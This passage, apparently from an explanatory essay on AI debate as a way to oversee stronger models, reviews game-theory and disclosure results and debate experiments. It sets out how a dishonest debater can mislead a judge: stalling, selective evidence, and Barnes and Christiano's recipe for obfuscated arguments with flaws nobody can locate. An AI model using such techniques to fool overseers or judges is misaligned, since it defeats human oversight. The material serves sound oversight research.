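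Alice must first split her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly claims four primes from 1 to 8, so she has to claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, correctly claiming one prime from 9 to 12 but claiming two from 13 to 16, where there is only one. Bob picks 13 to 16, and she claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to name either 15 or 16 as the prime. The judge checks the number she names, and Alice loses because neither is prime.

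If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her subtotals for the two halves must be wrong too, so splitting the sum can't remove the error. Sixteen numbers need four splits, and 2¹⁰⁰ numbers need only a hundred. Nothing Alice says before the last step is verified, but the final check makes it risky for her to lie at any point. The procedure requires Bob to know which half contains the error.

The check may never be needed. Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which two people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so by leaving it hidden he in effect concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game informally, but they ran no formal experiment with it.

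### When a few true facts are enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model called feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* A world is a list of features w₁, w₂, and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function f of those features, also a number between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns stating the value of one feature at a time, until each has stated N features.

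The judge can test one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey reason that a debater who lies will lose if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. They therefore analyse only true statements, which makes the model a disclosure game. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it, as the naive customer does. If the judge's final estimate is f̂ and the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second debater's is the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants the estimate to be closer to their own answer than to their opponent's.

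If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate favours the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. This is the same kind of security-level guarantee that the seller had with a proof. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the winning answer can be completely wrong in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey give several ways for this to happen:

- **One side needs more evidence.** Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a furnace passed inspection, each part had an even chance, and all ten did pass. The honest debater needs ten turns to prove it. With only five turns, the judge still thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance that all ten passed. The other debater just has to talk about something else.
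- **The last fact can reverse the answer.** If the question is whether an odd number of parts passed, nine results out of ten tell the judge nothing. If the judge expects most parts to fail, each newly revealed pass can swing the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.
- **A debater can stall.** A debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The opponent then has to spend a turn revealing the fix, or several turns if the fix is complicated, and may run out of time for the main argument.

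Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

They also find better results when a few features matter much more than the rest. If each argument can reveal only part of a feature, such as the city someone lives in but not the address, the answer can then be approximately right long before the debaters have revealed everything.

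In another case, some independent pieces of evidence support yes and others support no, like the pros and cons of a car. Each piece adds to or subtracts from the judge's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Both debaters show their strongest pieces, and the judge's error depends on the evidence they had no time to show. Suppose 32 equally strong pieces support yes and 8 support no, and each debater can show four. The eight pieces shown leave the judge's log-odds unchanged, although the full evidence strongly favours yes.

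### Measuring who has more to choose from

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) show in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* that a judge in this position can still do very well. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases mostly came with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows of 200 historical periods and believes that 40 of them had an increase, of which 32 support one side and 8 the other. Either side is equally likely to have the 32. Two economists, one for each side, know all the cases. Each submits four, and the politician checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses at once.

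Both economists can easily find four genuine cases, so the politician learns nothing when they do. But the one with 32 has many more sets of four to choose from. The politician can exploit this by announcing in advance a preference that has nothing to do with wages, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it.

A more systematic rule puts every set of four cases that either economist could submit into a single random ranking, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The stronger side has 35,960 possible sets and the weaker side has 70. Each set is equally likely to rank highest, so the weaker side wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2 percent. Asking for several cases at once helps because it increases the stronger side's share of the possible sets.

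| Cases per side | Stronger side's sets | Weaker side's sets | Chance that the weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

In general, if the side that should win has W possible submissions and the other side has L, a random ranking gives an average error of L/(W + L). Neither side needs to know what the other has, because each does best by making its highest-ranked submission. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that when the sides don't know each other's possible submissions, and the side that should win always has at least m of them and the other side at most n, there are debates in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

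If the economists do know each other's options, the politician can do better. The politician highlights each possible submission with a probability of about 0.45 percent, and a highlighted submission beats any that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted submissions, a coin toss decides the winner in advance. On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted submissions and the weaker side has 0.3. Even if the weaker side has one, each of the stronger side's highlighted submissions has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. Heckett and Conitzer show that such a rule can pick the right economist at least 99.99 percent of the time. As the ratio of m to n grows, the error falls faster than one over any polynomial in that ratio.

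Giving the deserving side more options can never hurt when both sides know each other's options, but it can hurt when they don't. Heckett and Conitzer describe a version of rock-paper-scissors that shows this. If the deserving side holds only the move that beats its opponent's move, some rule never errs. If it holds all three moves, it can no longer tell which one its opponent has, and every rule errs at least one time in six.

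Finding the best rule can be hard. Calculating the error of a given rule takes reasonable time relative to the size of the game's description, but deciding whether a rule with no errors exists is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of famously hard problems. The descriptions can also be huge, since a full rule for the minimum wage debate is a table of about 65 million rows by 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well debaters would respond to a compressed version. They also assume that the judge can commit to any rule in advance.

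For AI debate, the main limitation is that the rule favors the side with more valid submissions. This suits questions about which answer most cases support, but the rule would fail if one side had a single decisive proof and the other had thousands of accurate but irrelevant facts. The rule also requires a judge who can reject false submissions. If debaters can submit anything, both sides have the same options, so W equals L and the error is one half, as in the minimax argument.

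### When lying is possible but costly

There is a middle ground between proof and cheap talk, where a sender can lie but is penalized for it. Vaccari studies two fully informed senders with opposed interests who each report a number to a decision maker. In the furnace example, the number is how much the customer would gain by buying, so the customer should buy if the true number is positive. Telling the truth carries no penalty, and the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth.

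When lying costs money, there is no equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, because a sender whom the customer ignores would save money by being honest. There is also no equilibrium in which both senders are always honest, because the seller would sometimes gain by exaggerating if the rival always told the truth.

Full revelation is still possible in an odd form. Suppose the furnace is only slightly worth buying. The rival reports the true value, while the seller claims a value so high that the claim would not have been worth its cost if the furnace were bad. The customer correctly concludes that the furnace is worth buying. But the seller keeps exaggerating only if the customer would refuse to buy when both senders truthfully report the same small positive value. As Vaccari points out, the customer would then have to suspect that the rival had borne the cost of lying against its own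 interests. These equilibria disappear if the customer assumes, where possible, that only one sender has departed from the expected strategy, or if there is a small chance that the customer misreads a report.

In the equilibrium that remains, the senders sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate. If the seller were sure to be honest, the rival would lie just enough to change the customer's decision. The seller would exaggerate to cancel out the lie, the rival would respond with a bigger one, and so on until exaggerating was no longer worthwhile for one of them. That sender would go back to telling the truth, the other would no longer need to exaggerate, and the cycle would start again. No fixed pair of reports is stable, so both senders randomise. A customer who hears conflicting reports knows that at least one is false but can't always tell which, and sometimes makes the wrong decision.

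A debate that rewards only the verdict doesn't even impose this cost. A debater with the wrong answer who expects to lose by being honest risks nothing by lying, since the worst outcome is still a loss. A separate penalty for lies could change that, but it might have to be large. If the judge catches a lie 10 percent of the time and the lie otherwise wins, the penalty must exceed the value of nine wins to make lying unprofitable. If nobody else receives what the liar loses, the payoffs are also no longer strictly opposed.

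In Vaccari's model, the costs of lying protect the customer best when the right decision is clear. The senders lie when the choice is close, but if the furnace is very good or very bad, both tell the truth because the gain from overturning the right decision would be smaller than the costs of lying.

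## Do both debaters need to know the answer?

The economic guarantee requires only that the advocate whom the truth favours be informed. If the truth favours buying the furnace but the seller doesn't know it, a well-informed rival won't help the customer, because the rival gains by keeping quiet. But the favoured side changes from question to question, so over many questions either both debaters must be informed or the judge must be able to draw conclusions when neither proves anything.

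### When silence may mean ignorance

The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models always have the information, so a skeptical customer can treat silence as bad news. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its earnings. One of his answers was that a silent manager may have nothing to disclose. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) explains that sellers cannot prove they lack information, so buyers can't tell an ignorant seller from one hiding bad news.

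Suppose the customer wants to know whether a furnace will last ten years. A laboratory test gives the probability that it will, and before the test every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The seller has the test result 75 percent of the time and wants the customer's estimate to be as high as possible. If the seller hides every result below some threshold t, a skeptical customer's estimate after silence is

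(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t).

The first term in the numerator covers sellers with no result, whose furnaces average 0.5. The second covers sellers who are hiding a result, whose furnaces average t/2. If t is one third, the formula also gives one third, so a seller whose result is one third is indifferent between showing and hiding it. Every seller with a worse result stays silent, and unraveling stops.

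Half of the silent sellers in this equilibrium have nothing to show. A customer who assumed the worst would misjudge all of them. An estimate of 0.33 is right on average but still overvalues a furnace with a result of 0.1.

### Two advocates and the burden of proof

A second advocate can make silence easier to interpret. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute personally with one who hears the two opposing parties. Shin found that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. He attributes this to the burden of proof, meaning the arbitrator's choice of who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that Shin's two advocates get two independent signals while the investigator gets only one, which might also seem to explain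 the result.

In a simplified example, a furnace is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller has conclusive proof of which it is 90 percent of the time, the rival has it 30 percent of the time, and each shows the proof only if it helps their side. On average, both stay silent in 40 of every 100 cases. The furnace is bad in 35 of those 40, because the seller of a good furnace would usually have shown proof. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the seller rules against the seller when both are silent. This ruling is wrong only in the other 5 cases, so the arbitrator is right 95 percent of the time.

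An arbitrator who tossed a coin after silence would be right only 80 percent of the time. An arbitrator who investigated alone and found proof 60 percent of the time, the average for the two parties, would do no better. If each party had proof 60 percent of the time, silence would be uninformative, and an arbitrator who heard them would also be right 80 percent of the time. The advantage in this example comes from one party being much better informed than the other. Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, similarly traces the advantage to increasing returns, where each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last.

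A debate judge could use the same rule only if it knew which debater was more likely to have found the decisive fact. Two copies of one model usually start out equally likely to find it.

### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

Kartik and colleagues asked how a second sender changes what the first one discloses. In their main model, each sender may or may not be informed, the senders' evidence is independent given the truth, and the decision maker knows how to interpret silence. If neither hiding nor disclosing evidence is costly, adding a second sender doesn't change what the first discloses. Each sender discloses more than they would alone if hiding evidence is costly, and less if disclosing it is costly. These results hold whether the senders' biases are the same or opposed.

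In the ten-year example, suppose a second source has a 50% chance of revealing conclusively whether the furnace will last. Costs are in the same units as the customer's estimate.

| Cost to the seller | Seller alone hides results below | With the second source, hides results below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 to show a result | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 to hide a result | 0.20 | 0.10 |

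A theorem about disagreement explains this. If two people start with different beliefs, each expects new evidence to move the other closer to their own view, on average. With no costs, a seller at the threshold and a customer who has heard nothing both hold a belief of 0.33, so the seller expects the second source to make no difference on average and has no reason to change strategy.

When showing a result costs 0.15, a seller at the threshold believes 0.50, while a customer whose seller stays silent believes 0.35. The seller expects the second source to close half of that gap for free, so the gap now has to reach 0.30 before the seller will pay to close it. When hiding costs 0.15, the customer's estimate after silence is higher than the seller's. The second source will tend to lower it, which makes hiding less attractive. An opposed rival has the same effects as a neutral source. The rival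 never volunteers good news about the furnace, but the customer's estimate rises when the rival fails to produce bad news.

When disclosure is costly, a second source can leave the customer worse off. Suppose the seller always knows whether the furnace will last, the two outcomes are equally likely, and showing the proof costs 0.4. The seller of a good furnace gets 0.6 by showing the proof and at most 0.5 by staying silent, so the customer always learns the truth. If an inspector also reveals the truth 70 percent of the time, the seller of a good furnace can expect at least 0.7 from staying silent and stops showing the proof. The customer then learns the truth only 70 percent of the time. Kartik and colleagues report that adding a sender with the opposite bias can also harm the decision maker.

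The limits on a debater's words and computation mostly resemble disclosure costs. A debater that uses 100 of its 150 words on one quotation has 50 left for everything else, and it needs computation to find a flaw before it can report one. A debater would face a concealment cost only if somebody penalised omissions, as American regulators did when they fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. As a related penalty, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the verdict then fails to answer the original question.

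Penalties for silence can also backfire. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught withholding information pays damages to the buyer, and higher damages lead to less disclosure in a wide range of cases. Buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if they might collect damages later, which makes silence more profitable. A debate judge collects no damages, so a fine on a debater should work more like the concealment cost in the table.

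It is less clear that word limits make debaters withhold evidence as the table suggests. The senders' payoff in that model rises steadily with the decision maker's belief, while a debater's payoff depends mainly on whether it wins. Kartik and colleagues show that the result for free messages holds for any payoff that rises with the belief, but that the effects of costs can reverse when the payoff is curved. A debater also loses nothing by using more words until it reaches the limit.

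### Two copies of one model

Debaters built from one model are likely to have the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues also cover this case and find that opposed senders who may hold the same evidence each disclose less than they would alone. In the ten-year example without costs, suppose the seller and the rival each have a 75 percent chance of seeing the same test result. The seller now hides results below 0.50 instead of 0.33, because the customer knows that the rival might be hiding a good result. The rival hides results above 0.50. But one of them always wants to show the result, so the customer sees it 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the seller is alone.

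The economic argument is therefore compatible with debaters who know the same facts, as Milgrom and Roberts's senders did. Using copies as debaters becomes a problem when neither copy knows a relevant fact, such as the crack in the furnace that the laboratory missed.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, puts a number on what a second model adds. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in space and scores an output by how far it points in a preferred direction. If the better model scores K alone and the other has private knowledge worth η, debate raises the score by

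√(K² + η²) − K.

When K is 0.8, private knowledge (η) of 0.1 adds only about 0.006, while private knowledge of 0.6 adds 0.2. If both models represent the same knowledge, η is zero and debate adds nothing.

The formula assumes that debate pools what the models know and that a single model would give its best answer on its own. It therefore leaves out the main reason for debate, which is that a model rewarded for persuading a judge may not give its best answer. Two copies with identical knowledge could still deter each other from misleading the judge, but they could not correct an error that neither can detect.

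Young also finds that rivalry can waste private knowledge when a good answer requires both models to contribute. Suppose the answer scores 1.0 if both contribute and 0.6 if both play safe. A bonus of more than 0.4 for arguing one's own side then leads both to play safe. These debaters share the score, so their payoffs are not strictly opposed.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, but also when both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy.

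*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from surprising events, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction. The judge may also share the debaters' errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

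Giving copies different instructions doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) tested panels of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, on 262 hard mathematics problems. Telling the copies to be careful, critical or concise, and varying the randomness of their output, raised the share of problems that at least one copy initially got right from 67.8 to 70.0 percent. But after discussion, the majority was right on at most 63.7 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for the uniform panel. These panels had no separate judge, and a good one might have made better use of the extra correct answers.

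Shared blind spots bring back Dye's problem, because a critic that finds no fault with an answer may have missed it. Suppose 70 percent of answers are right and the critic never objects to a right one. If it catches 80 percent of wrong answers, an answer it approves is right about 92 percent of the time. If it shares most of the first model's blind spots and catches only 30 percent, the figure falls to about 77 percent, only 7 points better than having no critic.

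### Critics of code and logic answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much a critic's knowledge matters. The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from coloured grids. A program could check every answer, so they knew which ones were right.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a stronger model, the proposer, write and defend an answer. A critic, which was a second copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the answer, then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Because the critic was free to agree, both copies could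 win or lose together, so the experiment tests informed criticism more than strictly opposed payoffs.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves every answer can't score well.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points |
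|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

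The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairs, so that advantage can't explain why debate helped in only three. The critic's advantage over the proposer can't explain it either, because the same model was always better at checking answers than at producing them. Its success rate was 60 to 74 percent when solving problems alone and 76 to 91 percent when it only had to check. This does show that two copies of a model need not miss exactly the same mistakes, since a model can detect a mistake when checking an answer that it would have made when producing one.

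The results did follow the gap in accuracy between the critic and the judge. In the three successful pairs, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did without arguments. In the other two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. Judges in the successful pairs ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, so the critic's knowledge seems to have limited how well they did. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, as one would expect if copies share some blind spots.

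The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, judges had done their own checking in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. For the gpt-oss judge, that rate fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection, citing a special rule for zero that was not in the code.

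The experiment had only five pairs, and the better critics mostly worked with more capable judges, so it can't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's general ability. It also involved no training, and a critic trained to find flaws might do better. But the results suggest that the "informed advocate" condition is too weak as economists state it. Their receiver starts out knowing less than the senders, so an informed sender always has something to add. A debate judge may already be as good as the critic at spotting the relevant errors, and then the critic's knowledge adds little even if the critic is the better programmer.

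In another respect, the condition requires a critic to know more than it needs to. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample cases and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned the correct minimum, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program. The critic only had to identify a fault that the judge could check, not supply a working program. A critic that knew the program was wrong but couldn't say where would have helped much less.

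## Why can a debater who knows a claim is false fail to show where the error lies?

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob exposed Alice's wrong total because he knew at every split which half of the range contained the error. The original theoretical case for debate assumes that debaters always know this. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that human debaters often can't locate the error, even when they are sure the conclusion is false.

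### What debaters with unlimited computation could settle

Irving and colleagues based their case on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually consider such algorithms practical, unlike those whose running time doubles with each digit added to the question.

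PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a turn limit. The computer can play out one line of moves, erase it and try the next, so it needs little memory. But there are so many lines that it might not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal debaters reach the right answer in a polynomial number of turns. Let H be the judge's procedure, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can force a win if

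∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can make some statement x to which Bob has no successful reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can take this form, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. A judge who hears only one adviser can settle just the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them.

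The halving method from the prime-counting debate also works for other very long arguments. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a simulated machine after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If she must give the machine's state at each halfway point, 100 rounds of halving leave a single disputed step for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a similar dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. One debater names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the two argue about that lemma until they reach a single inference.

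In both cases, the debaters follow one branch of the argument, so the result is reliable only if the objector picks the right branch. To pick it in the simulation, Bob must know the correct state after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real computer could calculate one step at a time. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

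Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI systems would find compact ways of thinking about problems, even where a full explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. A debater could then explain only the parts that the judge needed to see. They also extended the theorem to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE, but again only for debaters with unlimited computation.

### Debates about physics

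To see how people would play the game, Barnes and Christiano organised debates about physics problems. The debaters knew a good deal of physics. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims, and the debate then moved to one of those claims.

Changes to the rules fixed several early problems. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes described a debate about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Cross-examination solved this. With AI debaters, the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient.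 This works because the honest debater knows where the trick is.

None of the rules Barnes and Christiano tried could deal with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. They wrote out examples for the iceberg question and for problems about a circular train track and a ball on a string. At every early split, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except to examine every claim. They believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been using.

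Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two of them, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the level where a judge would have to decide, the debaters' answers differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

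### How to build an argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for a debater, Alice, who has an answer to defend. She picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should help her case if she can assume it. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way. After many rounds, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

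Their example in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A ⇒ F, or "if A, then F".

In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims, A and "if A, then F", is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

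Alice can then split each claim again. She defends A with another uncertain statement, B, by claiming that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She defends A ⇒ F in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false.

| What is actually the case | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
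| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each step has a 25 percent chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and thirty rounds produce about a billion.

Alice never has to write out the billion steps. The debate follows one branch, so she only needs to invent two claims per round, while Bob may have to search the whole tree to know where to object. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem, and proposes new rules to address this.

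Looking inside Alice's network wouldn't help Bob much either. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But Bob already knows that the conclusion is false, and he can't learn which step is wrong from Alice's activations because she doesn't know.

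### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 percent. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90 percent chance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that Bob can do no better than random guessing if he chooses the steps himself.

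Bob can truthfully tell the judge that at least one step in Alice's argument is wrong and that he doesn't know which. But Alice can say the same thing when Bob defends the right answer in 1,000 correct steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who considers it reliable, and another who doubts it but can't point to an error. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and almost every step in the obfuscated one is correct too.

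A judge who initially considers an argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw in 1,000 steps learns very little from ten successful checks. The probability that it is sound rises from 50 percent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3 percent.

No simple rule for such cases works well. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, Alice's false argument survives ten checks 99 percent of the time. If the judge rejects any long argument that the opponent doubts, sound arguments also lose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw under the classic rules. Barnes told Filan that such a draw would be just as worrying as a dishonest win, because debates that always ended in draws would be unusable.

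### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but finding its factors is much harder. The debate question is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

Bob correctly answers yes. He reports that a standard test identifies the number as composite (not prime), and he offers a two-part proof that the test is reliable. He claims first that a certain lemma is true, and second that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

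Alice answers no. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and makes two claims. There is no prime factor up to X, and there is none between X and the square root. She chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side of it. (In Barnes and Christiano's wording, her second claim covers every number above X. But RSA-2048 has one factor on each side of its square root, so Bob could then tell at once that one particular claim was false.)

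Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false because his own proof is sound. If he could always tell which one, he could find the factor by making her split the range about a thousand times. Objecting reliably is therefore as hard as factoring the number. Alice replies that Bob's proof must contain a mistake she can't find.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look different. Bob's proof is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it should be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. He may be able to convince the judge of this, and Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count in his favour. Suppose the judge starts with 50 percent confidence in the proof and thinks Alice would have a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake if there were one. If she finds none, the judge's confidence rises to about 95 percent.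 The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that, like Alice's, depend on a hard search.

An obfuscated argument succeeds only if the honest debater can't persuade the judge that the opponent should have been able to find a flaw. The debater may fail because the opponent couldn't have been expected to find one, because the debater doesn't know whether the opponent should have, or because the debater knows from experience that the opponent should have but can't explain why. Barnes and Christiano think this is common outside cryptography, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

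### Can the debaters argue about whether an argument is suspicious?

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that Bob, instead of looking for the flaw, could argue that Alice's argument is of a kind that tends to hide flaws. This would work whenever the judge could clearly see the signs of such an argument.

Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument. One is that the argument doesn't match how its author actually reached the conclusion. But honest experts also rely on intuitions and shortcuts, and they may have to build a completely different argument for a judge who doesn't share them. The other sign is that the argument is long and fails if any one of its many steps fails, but this is also true of many honest arguments.

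Experts may still notice that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge who knows as little about mechanics as she does about quantum physics would have to take the expert's word that something was wrong, and Alice could claim just as confidently that her approach was normal.

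### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for obfuscated arguments in ordinary language is a set of examples that the researchers constructed themselves. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce such arguments in general. They had concluded from reviewing their own examples that a debater could become good at this with practice, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear how much obfuscation added in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse people.

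Supporters of debate have given several reasons not to be too discouraged. The physics problems were counterintuitive enough to confuse some people with physics doctorates, and someone who can solve such a problem one way may struggle to judge another approach. Leading physicists might also learn to find the flaws after a few weeks of practice, which seems plausible for these particular arguments. But the recipe requires only claims that are uncertain to both debaters, so if Alice were equally expert, she could choose harder ones.

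Supporters also note that the debaters couldn't use experiments or predictions, which have helped scientists resolve disputes that argument alone could not. An experiment could directly answer the question about melting icebergs. An experiment would be less useful for judging a plan whose consequences will take years to appear, because Bob would again need to know which step of the argument to test. A more modest reply is that debate might reveal enough of what a model knows to prevent a catastrophe, even if it fails on many difficult questions.

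Well-known experiments with language models have mostly used reading tasks, which reveal little about errors that neither debater can find. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem, but its debaters argued about a story hidden from the judge, as in the quotation experiments described earlier. A debater with the story can search it for the line that exposes a lie. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports that early debate experiments focused on this kind of task and describes changing debate to avoid obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

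### What debaters with limited computation can settle

Another response is to make both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start. Alice could no longer invent steps as she went along, and Bob could read every line before objecting. This works for an argument of 1,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that a complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computation to check every step, because each debater can write out a full proof and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for mistakes.

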